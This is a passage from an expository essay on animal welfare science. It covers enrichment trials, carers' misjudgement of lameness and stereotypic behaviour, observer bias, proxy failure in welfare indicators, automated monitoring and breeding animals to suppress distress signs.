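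These figures are compatible, because a small trial can find an improvement that is not statistically significant. In Alligood and Leighty's collection, the average trial had seven animals, and the most common number was four. If enrichment did nothing and each animal was equally likely to pace more or less, all four would pace less one time in 16. That is just above the usual threshold of one in 20, so a test that only counts how many animals improved would not reach significance even if all four did.

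Shyne found an average correlation of 0.46, so the presence or absence of enrichment accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the behaviour. Shyne also calculated that it would take 1,726 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero to cancel the result. Missing studies are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the calculation does not rule out a fault shared by the published trials, such as observers who expected an improvement.

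Enrichment seldom stops the behaviour completely. According to Alligood and Leighty, a 2007 review found no published trial in which it stopped completely in every animal. Swaisgood and Shepherdson thought weak methods severely limited what researchers could conclude from zoo research. They called for larger studies across several zoos and for trials with multiple baseline and enrichment periods.

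### Training and lone primates

The largest recent review of primates covers 248 trials of enrichment from 172 articles, on 55 species. Duncan and Pillay (2025), in *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates*, scored every outcome in a trial as +1 if it improved significantly, −1 if it worsened significantly and 0 otherwise, and then took the average:

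efficacy index = sum of the scores ÷ number of outcomes

If monkeys show less abnormal behaviour (+1), more social contact (+1), no change in activity (0) and more aggression (−1), the index is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. The average across all trials was 0.22.

| Type of enrichment | Average index |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 |
| Mental challenges | 0.31 |
| Feeding | 0.30 |
| Changes in company | 0.21 |
| Objects | 0.09 |
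| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Contact with people, without training | −0.11 |

Training ranked first, but its lead over mental challenges and feeding was not statistically significant. The negative score for human contact comes from only three studies, two of which had positive scores. No one knows whether training helps because of the trainer's company, the learning, or just having something to do.

The index counts how many outcomes changed, not how much they changed. Small trials bring it closer to zero because they detect few significant changes. It also counts any rise in aggression as a loss, which lowers the score for companionship, because monkeys in a new group often fight while they settle their ranks.

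Primates that lived alone had an average index of 0.30, compared with 0.18 for those in groups. Duncan and Pillay suggest that company already protects animals against stress, which leaves less for enrichment to improve. If so, the solitary primates gained more probably because they started out worse off, and the result is no reason to think that a puzzle can replace a companion. The highest average, 0.51, came from trials whose reports did not say how the animals lived.

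None of the studies concluded that enrichment was harmful, although some had negative scores. Journals may prefer positive results, and researchers may interpret mixed ones favorably. But enrichment does sometimes cause harm. Duncan and Pillay found three case reports of primates that swallowed enrichment material, suffered a blocked or perforated intestine, and had to be put down.

### Toys for two thousand mink

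A trial on fur farms avoided some of the usual weaknesses. The main experiment in *Benefits of a Ball and Chain* (Meagher, Ahloy Dallaire and colleagues, 2014) began with 2,032 young black mink from 508 families on three North American farms. In each family, one brother and sister received two balls and a hanging length of plastic chain or hose, and another brother and sister received no toys. Because the two pairs had the same parents and early life, differences between them were more likely to be due to the toys.

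Young mink with toys played 25% more than those without. As adults, 1% of the mink with toys attacked a glove that someone pushed into the cage, compared with 7% of the others. Severe fur-chewing was also rarer among the mink with toys, and the females weaned about 10% more young.

The mink mentioned earlier seemed to show more repetitive behaviour with enrichment because they were more active. Among adult siblings, this behaviour took up 15.3% of observations with toys and 11.7% without, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.068) even before the researchers corrected for activity. A farmer who judged the toys by repetitive behaviour alone might have removed them.

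Activity alone is a poor basis for judging enrichment. More activity was a goal in 34 of the 94 zoo trials, but it can be the wrong goal. *Less activity means improved welfare?* reports that pinyon jays, a social species, moved around less when they lived in pairs because they performed less stereotypic behaviour. *Early-life enrichment in American mink (Neogale vison)*, a 2025 trial, reports that mothers given extra enrichment around the time they gave birth performed less stereotypic behaviour and, if anything, rested more.

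Researchers can look for more specific signs than activity. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, reasoned that bored animals should take more interest in stimuli of every kind, and apathetic animals less. They presented 29 mink with ten stimuli, some pleasant, some neutral, and some unpleasant, such as puffs of air. Mink from barren cages approached every kind of stimulus faster than mink from enriched cages. The mink from barren cages were therefore probably bored, though a keeper could easily have mistaken their eagerness for good welfare.

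### When the novelty wears off

Meagher and colleagues saw the young mink using their toys in 2.4% of observations in summer and early autumn, but only 0.4% by February. The researchers had tried to prevent this decline by hanging the chains and hoses from a wire above the whole row of cages, so that a tug in one cage moved the toys in the next. Farm animals may ignore the objects people give them or lose interest after a while, according to SEFARI (2025), a group of Scottish research institutes. Captive cats can get used to a new scent within hours. Chimpanzees quickly tire of most objects, though Duncan and Pillay note that things they can tear apart hold their interest better. For example, they can tear the pages out of a book and then use it as nesting material.

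Half of the zoo trials in Alligood and Leighty's collection lasted 90 days or less. A trial that short may end before the animals lose interest in the enrichment, and its results would then be a poor guide to the following year.

But an animal may benefit from a toy it rarely touches. The mink with toys were less aggressive as adults, even though they hardly used the toys by then. Perhaps a few minutes a day were enough, or playing when young had a lasting effect on their temperament. To find out whether enrichment works, researchers have to measure the animal's condition as well as its interest in the object.

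It is also hard to keep observers from knowing which animals have enrichment, since anyone watching a mink for pacing can see whether there is a ball in its cage. Meagher and colleagues used measures less vulnerable to this bias where they could. When they recorded which mink screamed during handling, the handlers were farm workers who did not know what the researchers expected, and people scored the cages for cleanliness after the toys had gone. Most zoo trials rely on watching behaviour, and only ten of the 94 included a physiological measure such as stress hormones in dung.

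### Choosing what looks right to people

Some zoos have played recorded rainforest sounds to gorillas. One study found benefits, another had mixed results, and a third found no effect. A captive gorilla learns nothing from the sounds about food, rivals or danger, though they may suggest a richer life to a visitor. Duncan and Pillay suspect that this lack of information is why sounds do so little for primates in general.

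An exhibit's appearance also affects how people judge the animals' lives. Alligood and Leighty report that visitors' impressions depend less on the kind of enrichment than on how natural the exhibit looks. Respondents to the survey of zoo professionals considered many kinds of enrichment important but often provided only those that took the least time. Brereton and Rose (2022), in *An evaluation of the role of 'biological evidence'*, found that published enrichment for carnivores and parrots was more likely to draw on research about the species than enrichment for penguins.

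Enrichment can fail even when it has a sound biological basis. Eastern fence lizards spend much of their time off the ground, so Rosier and Langkilde (2011), in *Does environmental enrichment really matter?*, gave captive ones raised platforms to bask on. The platforms had no detectable effect on the lizards' activity, basking time, hiding time, growth, survival, body condition or stress hormones. Rosier and Langkilde concluded that researchers should test enrichment instead of trusting intuition, which is least reliable for animals so distant from us.

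The result does not prove that platforms are worthless to lizards. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and its measures could not show whether the lizards would choose a cage with a platform. Borgmans, in *The effect of environmental provisioning on stress levels in captive green anole*, says that the study was not well received and that most research does find benefits.

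An enrichment's success with one species is also weak evidence that it will work for another. When researchers gave the same feeding devices to brown lemurs and Mona monkeys, stereotypic behaviour fell in the lemurs and rose in the monkeys.

### Animals that no longer respond

Enrichment often does little to reduce repetitive behaviour in animals that have lived in barren cages for a long time. The behaviour may be only a habit left over from a bad enclosure, a possibility that *Re-Assessing the Importance of Evidence-Based Inputs* (2025) raises for zoos, or the enrichment may have failed to make the animals feel better.

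Tilly, Dallaire and Mason (2010), in *Middle-aged mice with enrichment-resistant stereotypic behaviour show reduced motivation for enrichment*, tested whether stereotypic behaviour that persists after mice move to better cages is only a habit. If it were, these mice should still value what the better cages offered, but they were less motivated to reach it. This suggests that the enrichment benefited them less, though it doesn't explain why they wanted it less.

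Naomi Latham, who studied laboratory mice at Oxford, found that some younger mice would push open a door more than three and a half times their own weight to reach an enriched cage. But according to *Research Training Scholarships*, from UFAW, the animal welfare charity that funded her, the mice that reacted most strongly to disturbance developed the most stereotypic behaviour and were the least likely to reduce it when given enrichment. The animals most in need of help may therefore improve the least, and a trial that reports only an average would hide them.

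An animal can also fail to respond for a reason that enrichment can't fix, such as illness. Duncan and Pillay mention a pig-tailed macaque that seemed not to respond to enrichment. After it died, an examination found that it had been seriously ill.

### Is losing enrichment worse than never having it?

Latham and Mason (2010), in *Frustration and perseveration in stereotypic captive animals*, raised some mice in enriched cages and others in standard ones, then moved all of them into standard cages at three months old. The mice that had lost their enrichment became far more stereotypic than those that had never had any.

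Latham and Mason looked for signs of frustration. The mice that had lost enrichment worked harder to get it back than the others worked to get it for the first time. The hardest workers differed from the rest of their group in levels of the stress hormone corticosterone after the move, but only among the mice that had lost enrichment. In the males, this hormone response also predicted how much stereotypic behaviour they performed 30 days later.

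In other experiments, an enriched early life has protected animals against stereotypic behaviour after a move to barren cages. Latham and Mason propose that losing enrichment frustrates animals in every case, but that early enrichment sometimes also leaves them with brains better at stopping a repeated action. Their own mice had not gained this protection. When an action stopped earning a reward, the mice from enriched cages persisted with it as long as the others did. Latham and Mason say all these results need replicating.

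Judgement bias tests, which infer mood from responses to ambiguous cues, give conflicting results. Starlings that moved from enriched cages to standard ones became more "pessimistic" than starlings with other housing histories. Brydges (2011) found that rats became more "optimistic" after moving from plain cages to enriched ones. But in *Development of an IntelliCage-based cognitive bias test for mice*, mice became more "optimistic" after researchers removed their enrichment and also restrained them. They stayed that way when the good conditions returned, so something other than the worse conditions may have caused the change, such as growing experience with the test.

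If Latham and Mason's result holds up, it is a stronger reason not to take enrichment away than not to provide it at all. The mice had three months in better cages, and a judgement about their whole lives has to count those months as well as the later frustration. The result would not show that they were worse off overall for having had enrichment.

It also complicates the design of trials. An animal that has just lost something is not in its original condition, so returning to baseline does not fully restore the conditions the trial started with. Suppose the bear's pacing rises to 26% when the feeder is removed, instead of returning to about 20%. The feeder then seems to have reduced pacing by 14 percentage points compared with this last period, but by only 8 compared with the first. The extra 6 points may be the effect of losing it.

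### Behaviour in the wild as a standard

In many trials, researchers count a change as an improvement if it brings animals closer to how their species behaves in the wild. They check this by comparing time budgets, which record the share of time animals spend on each activity. *What behavior is important behavior?* (2025) brings together 104 time budgets from 72 studies. Zoo animals generally showed more abnormal behaviour than wild ones, and often less foraging and reproductive behaviour.

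The comparison is rough. Few species had time budgets from both settings, so the review pooled whole orders, such as primates or carnivores, and some differences may only reflect which species researchers studied in each setting. Most of the estimates for these orders are also too uncertain to show whether the two settings differ. For example, reproductive behaviour in carnivores was 0.81 standard deviations more common in the wild, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 1.69.

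Only the ring-tailed lemur had enough data for a closer look. Wild lemurs rested for 52% of the time and zoo lemurs for 33%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from how observers classified behaviour, since sitting took up another 13% of the zoo lemurs' time and only the zoo studies recorded sleep separately. If the difference is real, a zoo that wants its lemurs to live as wild ones do should welcome more rest, even though it would count as a failure if success were measured by activity.

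Life in the wild also includes hunger, disease and fear. In the same review, wild nocturnal animals were much more vigilant than those in zoos, by 1.29 standard deviations. Zoo animals may watch for danger less because there is less of it, and few people would want to expose them to real predators to make them more vigilant. To make a similar point, the Canadian Council on Animal Care's *Environmental enrichment* asks readers to score a wild mouse and a laboratory mouse from −5 to +5 on each of the Five Freedoms, a British checklist that covers hunger, discomfort, pain and disease, fear, and the freedom to behave normally. The wild mouse has a clear advantage only in the freedom to behave normally.

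Defenders of the standard can reply that some hardship is useful. *Re-Assessing the Importance of Evidence-Based Inputs* argues that competition, predators and social life make wild animals resilient, and that zoos should imitate parts of these challenges by making daily routines less predictable. This supports copying the wild selectively, so zoos still need a way to decide which parts to copy.

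Fraser has suggested combining naturalness with preference. Alligood and Leighty describe his scheme as a table with two rows and two columns, which these examples illustrate:

| | The animal prefers to do it | The animal would rather not |
|---|---|---|
| **Natural** | A pig roots in soft ground | A tamarin hides from a hawk |
| **Not natural** | A gorilla watches videos | A sow stands in a stall |

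On this view, keepers should aim first for behaviour that is both natural and preferred. The scheme also allows for pleasures not found in the wild. Gorillas in one study chose to watch videos, and their favourites showed other gorillas fighting. Training, which had the highest average score among captive primates, also has no counterpart in the wild.

Natural behavior can also change with the seasons. Scattering mealworms encourages a blue-tongue lizard to forage, but in the wild these lizards are inactive and lose weight during the dry season, and captive ones often become obese. A keeper who encourages foraging all year may be copying one part of the lizard's wild life while disrupting its seasonal inactivity and weight loss.

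Ideally, researchers would test whether each natural behaviour benefits each species in each kind of enclosure. *Re-Assessing the Importance of Evidence-Based Inputs* calls this unrealistic, given how many species zoos keep. Wild behaviour is still useful for deciding what to try first, as it was with the fence lizards' platforms.

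## When the carer is also the judge

Researchers ran most of the trials described so far, but the person who decides day to day whether a cow, a horse or a dog is doing well is usually the person who feeds it. Carers know the animal far better than any visitor. But they may have grown used to its condition, they may see it mainly while busy with other work, and they have reasons to hope nothing is wrong.

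### Farmers and lame cows

Lameness is a fair test of carers' judgement because an outsider can check a farmer's estimate by watching the cows walk. *German Farmers' Awareness of Lameness in Their Dairy Herds* (Jensen, Oehm and colleagues, 2022) compared farmers' estimates with vets' scores on 765 farms. Farmers estimated how many of their cows were lame or "did not walk sound". On the same day, vets scored the cows' gait from 1 (normal) to 5 (severely lame) and counted a score of 3 or more as lame. The final analysis covered 84,998 cows. The table gives the median for each region.

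| Region | Lame cows, vets' scoring | Lame cows, farmers' estimate | Farmer's figure as a share of the vets' |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 23.1% | 9.5% | 43% |
| East | 39.1% | 9.5% | 24% |
| South | 23.2% | 7.1% | 30% |

The last column compares totals, so it doesn't show whether the farmers had the right cows in mind. Of the 58 farmers who said they had no lame cows, 20 were right, but 12 had herds in which at least a quarter of the cows were lame. Another 62 farmers gave a higher figure than the vets did.

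Farmers may keep the word "lame" for severe cases, but this seems to explain little of the gap between their estimates and those of vets or researchers. On average, farmers put lameness at 11.6%, and the vets found severe lameness in 11.4% of cows. But the two figures agreed poorly from farm to farm, so the match between the averages is probably a coincidence. In *Lameness in Beef Cattle*, 21 British farmers gave estimates that were on average 7 percentage points below a researcher's. After they had seen the scoring system, their estimates were still 6 points below.

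The German farmers might also have known the truth and hidden it. Jensen and colleagues doubt this, because the farmers knew that vets would score the herd that day, and most seemed concerned or shocked when they received the list of lame cows. These reactions are only the vets' impression, but they suggest that many farmers did not know.

Farmers who totally agreed that they were satisfied with their herd's health underestimated lameness the most. In the east, their median estimate was 5% of the vets' figure, compared with 20% among dissatisfied farmers, and the other two regions showed a difference in the same direction. However, only 57 farmers gave that answer, and none of the three results passed the strict threshold that Jensen and colleagues had set because they were testing 21 factors. Satisfaction may stop a farmer from looking for lame cows, or seeing few lame cows may make a farmer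 satisfied.

### Getting used to poor welfare

For *How accurate are we at assessing others' well-being?* (2014), Lesimple and Hausberger studied 373 horses in 26 French riding schools. They asked the person who knew the horses best to fill in a form about each horse's chronic problems, including repetitive abnormal behaviour. A trained observer then watched each stable for 18 hours over three days. She saw such behaviour in 37% of the horses, while the carers had reported it in about 5%.

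Carers' reports were most accurate in schools where between 20% and 50% of the horses performed the behaviour. In the seven schools where more than half did, carers reported very little of it. According to *Detecting Welfare in a Non-Verbal Species*, a later review, the carer at one stable where every horse performed some such behaviour reported none. Lesimple and Hausberger attribute this underreporting to overexposure, in which people come to see a sign of trouble as normal when most of the animals around them show it.

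The gap between reports and observations was also larger where the behaviour was more common, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If carers report almost nothing anywhere, the gap is bound to follow that pattern. The low reports from the worst stables are stronger evidence, although they come from only seven schools and one observer.

Carers also see less than a dedicated observer. Some horses may stop the behaviour when a carer comes near, because people have punished them for it. Among the German dairy farmers, only 32 of 720 checked for lameness as a separate task, and most of the others relied on noticing it during routine work. The 32 were not detectably more accurate, but the group was small enough that a real difference could have been missed.

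Dog owners can notice the signs of a problem and still not regard them as one. Pugs, bulldogs and other flat-faced breeds have short muzzles that can obstruct their breathing. *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders* (2012) surveyed the owners of 285 dogs that vets had referred to a specialist hospital. Owners reported how often their dog struggled for breath and what noises it made in four situations, and their answers were turned into a score out of 40. The 31 dogs with this airway disorder had a median score of 20, yet 58% of their owners said the dog had no breathing problem.

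These owners had themselves reported the evidence against their own judgment, but the dairy farmers seem not to have noticed many of the lame cows. Watching more carefully might help a farmer who overlooks a limp, but not an owner who thinks gasping is normal for a pug. Anyone assessing the pug should therefore ask its owner about particular signs, not only whether it has a problem.

*Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (Packer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2019) reports the same optimism in a larger survey of 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs. A fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their body shape, and 36.5% had trouble regulating their temperature. Yet 70.9% of owners thought their dog was in very good health or the best health possible, and only 6.8% thought it less healthy than average for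 its breed.

Packer and colleagues suggest that cognitive dissonance may be at work. This is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I love this dog" and "I chose a breed that suffers", and people can reduce it by changing one of the beliefs. The survey did not measure dissonance directly. It also recruited owners through forums and social media pages about these breeds, where enthusiasts gather. The dogs' median age was just over two years, so some may not have become ill yet.

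The owners were very attached to their dogs, so affection evidently does not guarantee accurate judgement. In northern Germany, farmers who said that seeing a cow in pain affected them noticed a smaller share of lameness than the 17 who disagreed or were neutral. The other two regions did not show this pattern, and it would be rash to conclude that sympathy makes people less observant.

### Seeing what one expects

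An outside observer has less of a stake in the answer but may still have expectations. Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) showed veterinary students pairs of videos of pigs, cattle and hens. Both videos in each pair showed the same behaviour, with slight changes so that the students would not recognise it. The students received true information about one and false information about the other.

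The false information changed the scores for all three species. The students recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions among pigs they believed had been bred for good social behaviour. They scored cattle as panting more when they believed the day was 5°C warmer. They saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens they thought were on an organic farm, and the size of this bias was related to their existing views of organic farming.

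Observer bias can affect counts as well as judgments of a hen's mood. In *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024) told some students that a flock of pigeons was near starvation and others that it was overfed. All the students then watched the same one-minute video, and each counted the pecks of two pigeons they chose. Those who said they expected hungry pigeons counted about 11 pecks a minute, and those who expected full ones counted about 7. Pigeons that the researchers picked at random averaged 1.3.

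The difference between 11 and 7 is uncertain evidence of bias. It appeared when the researchers grouped the 81 students by the expectation each reported, but not when they used the story each student had randomly received, and 24 students reported the opposite of their story. The students seem to have reported their expectation after counting, so what they saw may have influenced it. The gap between both groups and the random sample is clearer. Students mostly chose pigeons that were feeding, and a keeper who glances at whichever animal is active could make the same mistake.

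Expectations do not distort every judgement. In *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings*, false information about how long fish had been out of water did not detectably change how people scored the fish's reflexes. Even where context matters, it may shift an observer's scores without changing how the animals rank. In *The sensitivity of QBA assessments of sheep behavioural expression* (Fleming, Wickham and colleagues, 2015), 63 people rated the same ten clips of sheep on a truck twice, each time mixed with a different set of other clips. They judged the sheep more anxious in one session, but their ranking of the sheep on the main scale barely changed, with a correlation of 0.95.

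This suggests that a carer whose idea of "normal" has drifted might still know which animal is worst off, though probably not when the signs are hard to see. *Detecting Welfare in a Non-Verbal Species* describes a study of 161 riding-school horses in which physical examination found back problems in about 40%, while carers reported them in 12%. The examinations and the carers' reports hardly agreed on which horses had the problems.

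Expectations can also affect the animal itself. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* describes an experiment from the 1960s in which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues gave students rats to train. Some students believed their rats had been bred to learn well, and others believed theirs had been bred to learn badly. All the rats came from the same colony, but the supposedly bright ones performed better. Students may have handled these rats differently or recorded their performance more generously. Researchers can guard against such effects by not telling observers which animals received which treatment, but a carer already knows the history of an animal she looks after every day.

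### When keepers' ratings are reliable

Keepers see an animal over months and in many situations, so their ratings can capture things a short visit would miss. According to *Zoo Animal Welfare Assessment*, keepers who rate the same animals tend to agree, and their ratings correlate with physiological and behavioural measures. Clouded leopards that keepers rated as tense and as pacing a lot had more stress-hormone residue in their dung. Maher, Gibson and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Reliable Welfare Assessment Tool for Captive Hibernatory Bear Species*, asked keepers at several zoos to assess the same bear three times. The assessments were similar between keepers and when the same keeper repeated them.

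Researchers who rely on such ratings take some care to make them trustworthy. *Personality, Stereotypy, and Responses to Crate Entry in Captive Giant Pandas* used 19 raters with at least two years' experience, who discussed the meaning of each trait beforehand without mentioning particular pandas. The study kept the team fixed because keepers who rotate between areas can confuse their impressions of individual animals. *Comparative Personality Traits Assessment of Three Species of Communally Housed Captive Penguins* adds that raters must work independently and researchers must test whether the raters agree.

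Agreement does not prove that the raters are right. The staff of a stable where every horse weaves might all agree that the horses are fine. The leopard study is stronger evidence because it compared the keepers' ratings with stress hormones, which the keepers could not see, although these hormones also rise with excitement.

Replacing keepers with strangers would not solve the problem either. Gibbs (2023), in *The influence of stereotypic behaviour on non-experts' perception of the mental experiences*, showed members of the public 12 videos of animals. They rated a normally behaving tiger, zebra and frog more negatively than a shark and a giraffe performing stereotypic behaviour.

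Some zoos combine the two points of view. *The Royal Zoological Society of Scotland's Approach* (Gandia, Elliott and colleagues, 2024) describes an independent committee that reviews welfare policies and serious problems at Edinburgh Zoo and the Highland Wildlife Park. The committee meets three times a year, and two of its full members are keepers. The paper also mentions a survey of 311 zoo professionals that linked their own welfare to how they perceived their animals' welfare. If believing that an animal is suffering makes its keeper miserable, the keeper has a personal reason to believe otherwise, which is an argument for having other people assess the animal too.

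### What happens when people are rewarded for an indicator

The carers in these studies made mistakes even though nobody was paying them for a particular answer. Rewards can create a further problem, which John and colleagues (2023), in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails*, call proxy failure. It arises when someone with a hard-to-measure goal rewards others according to a proxy, a measure that stands in for the goal. People seeking the reward then have a reason to improve the proxy whether or not this serves the goal. As they find ways to do so, the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal.

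In *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, Browning and Veit (2023) argue that this happened with measures of stress. When animal welfare science took shape in the late 1970s and early 1980s, many scientists still thought it unscientific to talk about animals' feelings. To gain respect, researchers in the new field allied themselves with veterinary science and physiology. A leading definition of welfare at the time concerned how well an animal was coping, and researchers could measure stress without mentioning feelings. Heart rate and stress hormones therefore became standard indicators.

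In Browning and Veit's account, the goal is to improve animals' lives, and welfare scientists, the animal industry and policymakers respond to rewards. These rewards come from consumers' choices, ethical concern and the public's willingness to let an industry continue, rather than from a single regulator. Because these pressures have favoured lower stress, many researchers measure how a change in conditions affects stress hormones and make recommendations without asking what the hormone levels mean. Browning and Veit think this is partly why researchers neglected positive welfare, including pleasure, for so long.

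Their history is good evidence that stress was an incomplete measure and that researchers paid too little attention to what it left out. It is weaker evidence for proxy failure in the strict sense, which requires that the rewards weakened the link between stress measures and welfare. To show that, someone would have to find, for example, that farms had learned to lower hormone levels without helping the animals. Browning and Veit do not present such a case.

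Browning and Veit propose using a few indicators that represent different aspects of welfare and have direct causal links to it. John and colleagues had warned of a "proxy treadmill", in which people keep replacing or adding proxies as the old ones fail, but Browning and Veit expect a well-chosen set to become stable. One objection is that people can game a set of indicators just as they can game one. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that in any competitive system, whatever measure decides who wins becomes a target for the competitors.

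An invented example shows when the remedy would work. Suppose a supermarket pays dairy farms a bonus for doing well at a yearly inspection. A farm could improve all the indicators below by spending £60 per cow on better flooring, more space and gentler handling, or it could cheat.

| Indicator | A way to improve it without helping the cows | Cost per cow |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cows that are lame | Move lame cows to another site before the inspection | £20 |
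| Stress hormones in dung | Send samples only from the calmest cows | £15 |
| Time spent lying down | Put out deep bedding for the day of the visit | £30 |

If the bonus depends on lameness alone, cheating costs £20 and real improvement costs £60. If it depends on all three indicators, cheating costs £65, which is more than real improvement. Browning and Veit's remedy works best here because the indicators have little in common except the cows' welfare, so each needs a separate trick, which soon becomes expensive.

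But suppose the farm can choose which cows the inspector sees, and can keep a small show herd in excellent conditions for £25 per cow across the whole farm. This improves all three indicators at once, so cheating is again the cheaper option. Adding a fourth indicator would not help if the show herd did well on that too. The inspector would do better to arrive unannounced and choose the cows at random. The supermarket could also keep changing the indicators, but it would then be back to replacing them over and over.

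A set of several indicators can also leave something out. None of the three in the table measures whether a cow has company she likes or anything to do, so a farm might cut these to pay for the rest. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal as one of the main reasons measures fail, and people who disagree about what welfare is will disagree about what a set should include and how much each part should count. The remedy therefore works better against neglect than against gaming. Browning and Veit claim elsewhere only that other fields could "partially overcome" proxy failure in the same way.

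### Automated monitoring

Cameras and sensors can record animals all day, and software can analyse the recordings without the familiarity or guilt that may affect how a carer judges a limp. *Artificial Intelligence's Potential in Zoo Animal Welfare* (Liptovszky and Polla, 2025) describes farm systems that detect early lameness in cattle and sheep, udder infections, and signs that a cow is about to calve. Some systems distinguish healthy chickens from those with signs of avian flu with 98% to 100% accuracy.

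Zoos are behind farms in automated monitoring, partly because they keep so many species in complicated enclosures. Much of the work in zoos is on identifying and locating individual animals. One system recognises individual gorillas by their faces with 97% accuracy, so it can record how long each one uses a piece of enrichment. Another identifies individual polar bears with 86.4% reliability and locates them to within about 20 cm. Software has been less successful at interpreting what animals express. One program matched dog barks to the correct one of six situations 43% of the time, compared with about 17% by chance.

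Developers usually build these systems by supervised learning. People label recordings, for instance by marking each cow as lame or sound, and developers train the software to reproduce those labels. Many systems first locate the head, legs and other body parts in each frame and then classify the animal's posture or movement. Developers test the finished system on labelled recordings that were not used in training. Its reported accuracy is therefore how often its output matches the labels people gave.

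Those people often disagree with one another. The vets in the German study had photographs, videos and written instructions, but when they scored the same cows, their agreement was only 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* compared CattleEye, a commercial camera system, with human assessors who scored cows from 0 to 3. On one farm, one assessor gave the best score to 37% of the cows and another to 56%.

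Across the three farms, CattleEye gave one of the two worst scores to about 14% of the records, and the first assessor gave one to about 12%. But the assessor gave the worst score to 88 of the 6,040 records, while CattleEye gave it to 12. The system might help a farmer estimate how many cows need attention, but there is more reason to doubt that it would find the most urgent cases.

Consistent mistakes in the labels do more harm than random ones. If labellers mislabel 10% of cases at random, software can still learn the underlying pattern, although even a perfect system would appear only 90% accurate when tested against those labels. But suppose that 300 cows in 1,000 are lame and the labellers always overlook the 100 mildest cases. Software that reproduces their labels exactly will score 100% on the test and miss a third of the lame cows. The test result can't reveal this because the test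 labels contain the same mistake.

Labellers' expectations could enter the software in a similar way. If people rate hens as happier when they believe a farm is organic, a system trained on their ratings may learn to associate happiness with how organic barns look on camera. To avoid this, developers could hide the background from labellers, or use labels that do not depend on anyone's impression, such as injuries a vet finds when examining the hens' feet.

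General-purpose AI models can do some of these tasks without special training, but people still have to label the images used to test them. In *AI for One Welfare* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the rules of a European welfare protocol and a few examples, then asked it whether parts of a cow were clean or dirty. They used eight test images for each body part, half of them dirty, and ran each image ten times. With the images prepared in the way that worked best, the model was right 71% of the time for hind legs and 52% for udders. Always answering "dirty" would have scored 50%. The model recognised every dirty leg, but the paper's figures imply that it also called nearly 60% of the clean ones dirty. The test was tiny, and newer models may do much better.

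A system can accurately recognise a behaviour or condition that is not a valid measure of welfare. Even perfect recognition of dirt would not show how a cow is faring. On the invented farms described earlier, only 120 of the 300 animals that fared badly showed the sign. A camera that detected 90% of the signs would find 108 of the 300, and a flawless camera would find only 120. *AI for One Welfare* notes that current protocols lack validated indicators of how animals feel.

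Farmers who rely heavily on a monitoring system may also spend less time looking at their animals, which makes them less likely to notice what the system misses. Someone also has to decide how bad a reading must be before it sets off an alarm. If the alarms become too frequent to handle, the farmer can raise the threshold, and the screen will show fewer problems even though the cows are no better.

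## Changing the being instead of its surroundings

A carer can improve an indicator by changing the animal instead of its surroundings. A farmer whose sows bite the bars of their stalls could give them straw and room to walk, or could keep the stalls and breed sows that stay quiet in them. Breeding quieter sows differs from the usual proxy failure, in which someone tampers with a measurement or neglects what it leaves out.

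At least three different changes could produce a quiet sow in a stall.

| Change | What happens to the sow | Does she suffer less? |
|---|---|---|
| She no longer shows distress | She still wants to root in soft ground and is still frustrated, but she does not bite the bars | No |
| She no longer wants what she lacks | She has no urge to root | Yes, but she can no longer enjoy rooting either |
| She no longer feels the lack | She still has the urge, but frustrating it is not unpleasant | Yes, but she may have lost other feelings too |

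An inspector who counted bar-biting would record the same success each time. A demand test could identify the sow that has lost the urge to root, but it might not distinguish between the other two, because both might work to reach soft ground.

### Removing the sign

In *Evolution of Peromyscus leucopus Mice in Response to a Captive Environment*, Lacy, Alaks and Walsh (2013) started six populations with the offspring of 20 wild mice from an Illinois nature reserve. In two populations, they bred from the mice that spent the least time flipping backwards off the cage lid and gnawing the bars, which they took as signs of poor adaptation to captivity. In two others, they paired mice more or less at random, and in the last two they chose pairs that would preserve genetic diversity.

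By the sixth generation, flipping had almost vanished from the two populations selected against it. By the eighth, it had doubled or tripled in the four unselected populations. One selected population died out at the ninth generation, when its last two pairs failed to breed. In the other selected population, the total weight of young that each pair weaned fell by 29% over 18 generations, while it rose by about 70% in three of the four unselected populations.

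Inbreeding may have contributed, since it built up faster in the selected populations, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The surviving selected population reached an inbreeding coefficient of 0.295 (0 means that an animal's parents are unrelated). One of the randomly paired populations reached 0.274, and its breeding still improved. Mothers that flipped more also weaned more young. Each additional 10% of the time that a mother spent flipping was associated with about 4.6 grams more weaned young, compared with roughly 40 grams per pair at the start.

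Lacy told Mason and Kitchenham that the mice with little flipping seemed inactive and overweight. This is only an impression, but it fits the evidence that some animals respond to hardship with inactivity. Successful breeding does not show that an animal feels well, so the selected mice may have felt no worse than the others. But anyone who judged the programme by flipping alone would have called it a success, even though one population was dying out.

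The experiment also suggested that the cages mattered. Mice that grew up in the wild and then lived in the laboratory for about ten months spent only 0.2% of their time flipping, compared with 13% for the first generation born there. Changing how the mice grew up might have reduced flipping without selective breeding, though the experiment did not test this.

Some horse owners physically prevent crib-biting with a crib-strap, a leather collar with hinged metal plates. McBride and Cuddeford (2001), in *The Putative Welfare-Reducing Effects of Preventing Equine Stereotypic Behaviour*, observed four crib-biters for 11 hours with the strap and 11 hours without it. With the strap, crib-biting fell from about 80 bites an hour to 3, but cortisol rose from 33.8 to 48.7 nanograms per millilitre of blood.

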